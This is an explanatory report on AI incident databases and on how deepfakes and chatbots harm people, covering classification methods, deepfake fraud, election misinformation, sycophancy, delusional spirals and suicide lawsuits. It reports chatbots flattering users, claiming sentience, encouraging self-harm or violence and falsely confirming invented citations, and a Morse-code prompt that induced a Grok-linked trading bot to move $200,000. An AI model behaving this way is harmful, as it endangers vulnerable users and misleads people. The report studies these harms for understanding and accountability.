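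*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a full question instead of keywords. The question specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event counts as harm, and over what period. A language model then sorts incidents into full and partial matches. If the question is about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, an adult who died the same way is a partial match. When there are many partial matches and few full ones, the question may be too narrow. A keyword search gives no such warning because it only checks whether a word appears in the text.

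### Labelling by language model

Simon Mylius built the classifier behind MIT's labels while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the steps:

1. The tool gathers all the reports on an incident and sends them to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models.
2. The model summarizes the incident, lists the harms and picks categories from MIT's risk taxonomies.
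3. In a separate request, the model rates how severe each harm was. It sees only the list of harms, because commentary in the news stories had led to wrong ratings.
4. The tool stores a short justification for every choice, as well as a rating of whether the reports held enough information.

The stored justifications are an advantage over keywords because anyone who doubts a label can look up the model's reasons for it. In early spot checks, Mylius found that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

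MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test that followed in 2026, a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each labelled the same 10 incidents. They then discussed their differences and settled on joint answers. Eight language models labelled the incidents under the same instructions. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with the joint answers at least as often as the two reviewers had originally agreed with each other.

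Several models passed the test for three of the five taxonomies, including the one for broad types of risk. The models did badly at assigning incidents to the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 passed the test for every taxonomy.

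These results are encouraging but weak evidence, as MIT largely accepts. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them, and they plan to keep a separate set for testing in future. The sample was also so small that a model that agreed with the reviewers on 8 of the 10 incidents could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

MIT says that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This doesn't mean that the classifier is as good as an expert, because experts can agree with their consensus more often than with each other. Suppose two reviewers agree on 70% of incidents and settle each disagreement by choosing one of their two answers. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on 85% of incidents, on average. A classifier that matches it on 70% would meet MIT's standard but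 do worse than the reviewers. MIT calls the resulting patterns "indicative" and advises people to validate them.

Repeating the task is an easy extra check. When each model labelled an incident three times in the pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compares incidents in the database with the risks that developers foresee, also used three runs and kept the labels that appeared at least twice. This removes random errors, but not those a model repeats because it misunderstands a category.

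Using different models should catch more of those errors. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of security problems in language models, had three models vote on each of 6,639 incidents and treated disagreement as a sign of an ambiguous case. But its researchers could check the labels' accuracy by hand only for the security incidents, not for the 342 that read like news stories, which are most similar to the entries Paligo sorted.

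None of this work tests the 49% directly, because MIT's taxonomies don't record hardware, but a fairly small project could. CSET classified 200 randomly chosen incidents to check whether its account of how AI does harm still fit the database. If two people labelled the hardware in a sample of that size, they could estimate software's share to within about seven percentage points either way, a narrower range than 49% to 73%.

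## Are chatbots the largest group among the software incidents?

Chatbots are almost certainly not the largest group. PPC Land put them first in its list of harmful software, but Paligo gave no figure for their share. Others have sorted the same database into finer categories and found far more deepfake incidents than chatbot incidents in recent years. The size of the gap depends on what counts as chatbot harm, because the language models behind chatbots also draft court filings and run AI agents, and some chatbots now make pictures.

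### Sorting by purpose

MIT's classifier also assigns each incident a "primary purpose" for the AI system involved. MIT reports that the most common purpose is deepfake video generation. MIT's tracker covers nearly the same incidents that Paligo used. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the tracker covered 1,366 incidents in March 2026, the month of Paligo's count.

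The MIT AI Risk Repository's yearly breakdown shows that incidents with video, voice and image generators have grown sharply since 2022 and now make up about half of those reported. If each incident has only one primary purpose, chatbots, cars, facial recognition, recommendation systems and everything else together make up the other half.

This is a recent change. Booth (2026) traced it using MIT's labels in the TIME magazine article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Before 2023, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in incidents. Since then, deepfake video has appeared in more incidents than all three combined.

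MIT also sorts incidents by type of risk. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors and 22% to failures and limitations of the AI systems. For 2025 alone, the share attributed to malicious actors was 57%. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 were classed as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, or about 27% of the database.

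Malicious use overlaps with deepfakes but also includes other kinds of incidents. For example, Google alleges that one group used its chatbot Gemini to create phishing sites for text-message scams (Incident 1534). So the 57% figure means that people with bad intentions were behind most of the 2025 incidents, but it doesn't show which tools they used.

A separate count by the cybersecurity outlet Cybernews compares the tools more directly. According to TechRound, a British startup news site, Cybernews reviewed the database's 346 incidents for 2025 and found deepfakes in 179 (52%). ChatGPT appeared in 35 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. If none of these incidents overlap, the four chatbots account for 68 (20%). Most incidents have no named tool, so the real number is probably higher, but chatbots would need another 111 incidents to match the deepfake count.

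The Cybernews figures are another sign that Paligo's 49% is too low for software as a whole, at least for recent incidents. In 2025, deepfakes alone exceeded that share, even without counting chatbots or recommendation systems. The two figures are compatible because Paligo's covers all years, including those when deepfakes were rarer.

### An editor's grouping of 257 incidents

The database's roundups group new incidents by theme. Atherton sorted 109 added from February to April 2026 and another 148 added from May to July. Most of these 257 incidents were added after Paligo's count. The table merges a few groups whose boundaries changed between the two roundups.

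| Group | February–April | May–July | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 | 49 | 19% |
| Political fakes and influence operations | 16 | 25 | 41 | 16% |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 | 29 | 11% |
| Physical systems | 7 | 18 | 25 | 10% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 24 | 9% |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 | 23 | 9% |
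| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | 23 | 9% |
| Chatbots: self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 | 20 | 8% |
| Policing and institutional decisions | 7 | 8 | 15 | 6% |
| Pricing, employment, profiling and gambling | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3% |

Chatbots rank eighth of ten on this list, behind physical systems. But Atherton's chatbot group is narrow, covering mostly cases in which the conversation itself was the danger, such as that of a user whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced. When a lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented, the incident is grouped under formal records instead.

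If all 29 formal-record errors counted as chatbot harm, the chatbot total would rise from 20 to 49, the same as scams. In the May–July batch alone, chatbots would lead scams 30 to 27.

Not all 29 incidents belong there. In Incident 1503, an AI system for reading out names at an Arizona college graduation skipped some graduates and misannounced others. In Incident 1379, a Florida woman went to jail after an ex-boyfriend allegedly submitted a fabricated screenshot of text messages as evidence. Neither is obviously a chatbot error. But some chatbot errors are in other groups. Grok reportedly called a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu a deepfake, and West Midlands Police in England reportedly relied on false intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot when deciding on a ban on visiting football fans. Atherton filed the first under political incidents and the second under policing. A total of about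 49, give or take several, is therefore reasonable for a broad definition of chatbot harm.

But if chatbots are defined broadly, deepfakes should be too. Atherton sorts deepfakes by use, so they are spread across the groups for scams, politics and sexual images, which together hold 113 incidents, or 44% of the total. Some of the 113 involve no faked media, such as the covert campaigns in which accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT. Judging by titles and group descriptions, though, roughly 50 of the 64 incidents in these groups from May to July involve a synthetic image, voice or video.

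One could also add all 23 incidents with AI agents and cybersecurity, on the grounds that language models run most of these systems too. The language-model total would then be 72, still well short of 113.

The numbers of chatbot incidents and scams are much closer, and the editor's research could easily have determined which was higher. Atherton was searching news from southeastern Europe for missed incidents, and at least nine of the 22 scams in the February–April batch came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without those nine, the broad chatbot total would be higher than the scam total, but deepfakes as a whole would still lead.

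The ranking also does not reflect the size of each incident. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They found two matching incidents in the database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three were safety tests. The other three described a wider problem, and one of those drew on OpenAI's figures about its users. Mostly because of these three, the researchers estimated that the 12 incidents represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Deepfakes pose a similar problem, since one fraudulent advertisement can reach a very large audience.

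### How deepfake fraud works

Most of the scams in the recent batches use a faked person. Atherton had already described deepfake fraud as a default business model in the roundup before these two. The fraud usually takes three steps.

Scammers start with the likeness of someone their targets already trust. Politicians, broadcasters and celebrities have left many hours of public recordings, which a voice-cloning or face-animation program can turn into a video of them recommending something. The trusted person varies from place to place, but the rest of the scam can stay much the same. Atherton lists fakes of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, of an emergency physician in Albania who appeared to endorse a "miracle" cream, and of clinicians at a London hospital trust who appeared to recommend weight-loss patches.

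Scammers then pay a social media platform to show the video as an advertisement, and the platform helps them find an audience. The advertisement often links to a copy of a news site or to a fake trading platform. The AI Incident Database's *Synthetic media technology developers* page describes sponsored posts on Reddit that imitated the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian to promote purported AI investment platforms. Scammers also hide from moderators by "cloaking", or showing a harmless page to anyone who seems to be checking the advertisement and the real page to everyone else. One network reportedly used cloaking across 15,500 web domains (Incident 1486).

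The last step, payment, may not need AI. The victim opens an account and transfers money, often in cryptocurrency, which is hard to get back. Fake platforms commonly show invented profits to encourage larger deposits, then block withdrawals.

Incident 1509 has all three steps. A deepfake of Martin Lewis, a well-known British personal finance adviser, promoted a cryptocurrency scheme on Facebook, and a self-employed father in Somerset reportedly lost £140,000. Losses in other cases range from a few thousand dollars to nearly $1 million. The largest was in a scam that targeted an elderly person in Ontario with a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney.

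Some scammers call the victim directly instead of using an advertisement. Cybernews found that a Florida woman lost $15,000 after hearing a clone of her daughter's voice. A call like this takes less preparation than a fake trading platform and gives the victim little time to check the story.

The database holds only a tiny part of this activity. Bacon (2026) reports in *AI is giving hackers an edge* that, according to the FBI, Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025. That figure isn't limited to deepfakes, but it gives some idea of how much money is involved.

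### Why nobody knows who made the tool

More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Atherton told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, reports name Meta but don't identify the tools the scammers used.

This is understandable, because the victim sees only the finished video and the person who made it has reason to stay hidden. The file may not show which software made it either. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs back a standard called Content Credentials, which attaches watermarks and information about a file's origin. But a scammer can pick a tool that doesn't support the standard, and some of the attached information is easy to remove. Open-source models make tracing even harder, because people can run them on their own computers, where no company keeps a record of the output.

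Incidents with no named product distort any ranking by product. People who talk to ChatGPT know what it is called, and if they sue, the complaint names OpenAI. Someone who falls for a deepfake of Martin Lewis has probably never heard of the program that produced it. This helps explain why ChatGPT is the language model Paligo finds named most often, even though unnamed deepfake tools account for many more incidents. Because those tools are unnamed, some of the fakes may have come from chatbots.

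### Sexual images, and chatbots that make them

The two batches from 2026 contain 23 incidents of synthetic sexual images or sexualized harassment. Students in Texas, Tasmania and Illinois reportedly made or shared fake nude images of classmates. Someone reportedly used fake nude images to extort money from a man in Wichita, Kansas. Seven of the incidents in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of privacy and ethical problems with AI, combined non-consensual images with harassment. All seven targeted children, and students made the images.

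The tools for this used to be mostly separate from chatbots. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that every "nudification" tool identified in the reports was built on an open-source image model such as Stable Diffusion.

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, blurred this distinction. Users of the social network X can give it instructions in ordinary language. After an update in late December 2025, users began asking it to sexualize photographs of real women and minors, and it did. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

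Grok is a chatbot by its interface and an image generator by its output, so an analyst who has to choose one category could defend either. Atherton's groups follow the type of harm, which scatters Grok across at least four of them:

- **Sexual images.** Users reportedly had Grok sexualize pictures of Renée Good, a woman killed in Minneapolis, and a Pennsylvania man allegedly used it to create child sexual abuse material.
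- **Privacy.** Grok reportedly disclosed an adult performer's legal name and date of birth.
- **Politics.** This group includes the mistaken verdict on the Netanyahu video.
- **AI agents and cybersecurity.** An X user reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that induced a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* allows more than one label per incident. It tags New Mexico's December 2026 lawsuit against xAI over sexual images of children as both "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots". Two labels describe xAI's Grok better than one, but they make the shares for chatbots and image generators overlap, so the two can't be compared as separate groups.

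Other chatbots raise the same difficulty. Someone used a ChatGPT image of a nonexistent homeless man in false reports of burglary and sexual battery in Florida (Incident 1479). Few titles in the 2026 batches name a chatbot as the source of a fake image, so moving those incidents would barely change the ranking. But most reports of deepfakes don't name the tool, and if many of the unnamed tools were chatbots, much of the gap between the two groups would depend on how the groups are defined.

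### Counts from other sources

In most studies that go beyond the AI Incident Database, deliberate misuse and faked media account for the most incidents, though one study offers stronger evidence that chatbots are the largest group.

Li and colleagues combined the database with AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers labelled the causes by hand and could give an incident more than one. The most common cause was malicious use, with 198 incidents (40%). Hallucination, in which a system presents false claims as fact, was a cause in 56. Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes.

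Text systems were involved in 219 incidents, more than systems that produce images (93), video (76) or audio (49). Another 62 incidents involved systems with more than one kind of output. Images, video and audio together account for 218 incidents, one fewer than text. Chatbots are therefore the largest group if every text generator counts as a chatbot and deepfakes are counted separately by medium.

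That reading uses the word "chatbot" very loosely, because the text incidents also include machine-written stories that flooded magazines with submissions. The study appeared in 2025, so it missed much of that year's growth in deepfakes. It is still a useful corrective to MIT's ranking, because text generators cause a great many incidents, and their total looks smaller when analysts file those incidents under law, journalism or education.

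*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* analyzes 202 reports of privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, all from AIAAIC. The most common type was non-consensual imagery, impersonation and fake content. Limiting the sample to privacy and ethical incidents somewhat favors this result, since a fake nude image is a privacy or ethical problem and a car crash usually isn't. In 31 of the incidents, deepfakes posed risks to military, judicial or political affairs. The paper traces only 25 incidents (12%) to technical faults in the AI and 69 (34%) to the actions or mistakes of people using it. The study also isn't fully independent of the AI Incident Database, because AIAAIC covers most of the same incidents.

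The OECD's monitor has by far the largest sample, with about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. It draws on a service that, according to the OECD, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Its criteria for including an entry are much looser than Atherton's. One entry records a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse, a harm that has not occurred.

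| Study or monitor | Where the incidents come from | Sample | Leading category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | 499 generative AI incidents | Malicious use by cause; text by output |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | AIAAIC, 2023–2024 | 202 privacy and ethical incidents | Non-consensual imagery, impersonation and fake content |
| OECD monitor | News stories, gathered automatically | About 19,533 incidents and hazards | Content generation, in a sample of 17 |

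The OECD entry in the last column is based on a very small check of 17 entries dated 1 December 2026. Six are tagged as content generation and two as chatbots. Both chatbot entries, the Grok lawsuit and a suit by parents against Google over Gemini in schools, are also tagged as content generation. Six of the 17 entries are hazards.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of press coverage over time.

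## How do chatbots harm people?

Recent counts include fewer incidents involving chatbots than deepfakes, but chatbot harms are often easier to study because a conversation leaves a transcript. Chatbots mainly harm people in three ways. Some people rely on a chatbot's false statement. Others have long conversations that reinforce delusions, dependence or suicidal thoughts. In a few cases, a chatbot allegedly helped a user who was planning violence, and the company didn't warn anyone. Courts and regulators have made firm findings about false statements, but most claims about mental health and violence are still allegations in lawsuits.

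### Why chatbots make fluent mistakes

A language model writes by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. Grammar and style follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model gets them right almost every time. But many facts follow no pattern. For example, no one can work out a stranger's birthday from their name.

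*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links a model's error rate on facts such as birthdays to how often those facts appear in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The wrong dates read as smoothly as the right ones, so a reader can't tell them apart by style.

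Developers could train the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage that. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and takes away $k$ points for a wrong answer. If a guess has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

Most tests set $k$, the penalty for a wrong answer, at zero, so even a wild guess scores better on average than answering "I don't know". With a penalty of three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests therefore also tune them to guess.

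Letting a chatbot search the web helps, but it may find an outdated page or misread a good one.

### From Air Canada to the courtroom

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, and Air Canada refused the application.

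Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

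The Civil Resolution Tribunal's finding against Air Canada covers every step from the chatbot's false statement to Moffatt's loss, but it's weaker evidence about language models. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answer may well have come from an older system with a badly written script.

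The consultancy Deloitte used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a review for which Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid about A$440,000. The review examined the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the review in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version that October disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. The proven harm is that taxpayers paid for work they couldn't trust, and nobody has shown that a welfare recipient was harmed.

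A case in the state of Victoria came closer to hurting someone. In September 2024 the state's information commissioner reported on a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The child's father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report presented the doll as a strength of the parents, who were giving the child "age-appropriate toys". The commissioner found that this downplayed the risk, although it didn't change the case's outcome. A departmental review found about 100 cases from the same work unit with signs that staff may have used ChatGPT, and the commissioner ordered the department to block it and similar tools.

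Unlike an invented reference, the doll was real, but the text put it into a stock phrase that suits most families and was badly wrong for this one. Checking citations would not have caught this. Someone who knew the case had to read the sentence and notice the error.

Judges now regularly deal with citations invented by chatbots. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on six nonexistent decisions. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is a poor check because the second answer comes from the same process as the first. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about such errors. The list had grown to several hundred decisions by the end of 2025.

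Law probably supplies so many cases because legal mistakes are unusually easy to catch. The opposing side has good reason to check each citation, and the judge then describes the error in a public ruling. When someone asks a chatbot about a medicine at home, nobody checks the answer or publishes its mistakes. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If this is true, the harm is far worse than any in the cases above.

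### How often are the answers wrong?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests. The largest, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered 151,872 answers from seven AI services on 63 closely fought races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR the October results for questions about how to vote. About 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had an error that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline or the day of the election. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four services averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same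 number of questions.

Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on Claude's regular website. Either way, which chatbot a person uses seems to matter more than any overall average.

Other tests found higher error rates. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates as high as 48%.

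| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Answers about how to vote | 13.9% wrong or outdated |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Answers about elections | Nearly 36% with at least one factual error |
| Review covered by Wilkins, November 2026 | 3,000 voter guides | Errors at rates up to 48% |

These figures are less contradictory than they look, because a longer answer contains more facts that could be wrong. If an answer makes ten claims that are each 95% likely to be right, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. The 48% is also the top of a range, not an average.

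Elections are a hard subject too, so none of these rates should be applied to chatbots in general. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models on election questions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that voting rules vary by state, often by county, and may change between elections. Only one or two reliable pages may cover a local rule, and hostile groups can exploit this shortage by publishing false pages.

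The rates also go out of date quickly. Around 2 February 2026, when the nonprofit States United was partway through its own tests, Google's AI began giving lists of links instead of written summaries. Such a list can't misstate a deadline, but it leaves the user's question unanswered. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, the change was uneven and seemed more pronounced for election questions.

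None of these tests measured how many people acted on a wrong answer and lost a vote as a result.

### How long conversations can go wrong

After the first stage of training, developers usually tune a chatbot with human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot toward answers that the second model scores highly. This makes chatbots much more useful, but it also rewards flattery, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that human raters sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given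 too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It's mostly a nuisance when someone wants comments on a poem, but it can be dangerous for someone who is developing a delusion. The user suggests they may have made a great discovery, and the chatbot agrees and adds details. The user comes back more confident and with more to discuss, and the chatbot bases its next reply on the whole exchange, including its own earlier praise. A friend would probably object at some point, or at least get tired and end the conversation.

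A chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety training was more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, it said, ChatGPT may correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages it may give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. This probably happens because developers train and test safe behavior mostly on short conversations. After thousands of lines of intimate talk or role-play, a conversation looks very different from those examples, and the most likely reply is one that matches the earlier messages.

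### What 391,562 messages contained

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study. The researchers analyzed the chat logs of 19 people, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

Because of how the researchers found these people, the study can show what a bad case looks like but not how many users have one. Some people answered a survey that asked for volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and journalists referred a few. The researchers then left out logs without signs of delusion.

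The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label the logs. The model matched the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 messages, which is only moderate agreement (kappa = 0.566). The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more (kappa = 0.613).

The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. It told one user, for example, that an insight could become "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% of its messages, it claimed or implied that it was sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues present this as a correlation. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved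 may be more likely to turn romantic.

Two of the researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 labelled suicidal and 82 of the 133 labelled violent. These counts are probably too low, because nobody could check the other 391,000 messages by hand for cases the model had missed.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
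|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One message can count in more than one row. The last figure in the table is uncertain because the paper gives 33.3% in two places and 17% in another. The 17% may be an error, since it nearly matches the figure for discouraging violence. Even if 17% is correct, the chatbots encouraged violence about as often as they discouraged it.

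One of the 19 users believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The 69 suicidal messages could come from just a few people, so the percentages are not a failure rate for chatbots in general. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. A smaller share were with GPT-5, which still showed sycophancy and delusional content, but there was too little data to compare the two models.

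### How many users are in distress?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

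ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause these people's distress. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them, and some will mention it to a chatbot that is always available. The chatbot's response matters. OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what was acceptable, so this shows improvement by the company's own standard.

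Independent evidence on the overall effect is thin and mixed. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. They also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These findings can both be right, because a therapy chatbot built for a trial is very different from a general one that users can instruct to play almost any role.

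One fairly large experiment has studied dependence on chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or voice, but participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have chosen to talk to it more.

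### The Raine case and the problem of cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that over several months it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from telling his family and offered to help draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that no one intervened.

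OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it said that the full transcripts show ChatGPT urging him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms by bypassing its safeguards. Both accounts of the transcript could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still give a dangerous answer at other times. OpenAI itself has described this weakness in long chats.

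The litigation has since grown. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that helps represent the Raines, has filed a dozen earlier complaints against OpenAI in California. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of these are now combined in a single proceeding, No. 5431, and that four more suits filed in October should join it. One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. According to the same article, dated 1 December 2026, the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, so the Raines' central claim appears to be undecided.

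In January 2026, court filings showed that Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, had agreed to settle several other families' suits over harm to teenagers. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14, filed one of the suits. Settlements compensate families but don't determine whether the chatbots caused the harm.

It is generally hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a suicide, because a transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and what happened afterwards, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and the people who spend the most hours with a chatbot may already have been the most isolated. A company can nearly always point to earlier signs of illness, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. But an existing illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because a bad reply is most likely to hurt a vulnerable person.

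With enough data from companies, researchers could compare similar users who happened to get better or worse versions of a chatbot, such as those before and after the flattering update of April 2025. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized records of harmful conversations and of borderline ones that ended well, because researchers need both to tell which warning signs predict harm.

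State governments suing OpenAI may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, and the main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that it called its products safe when they were harmful. That charge depends largely on whether the company misled people.

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI ended open-ended role-play for users under 18. Neither change proves liability, and there is no public data on how much harm either has prevented.

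### Violence

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at its secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. She opened another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

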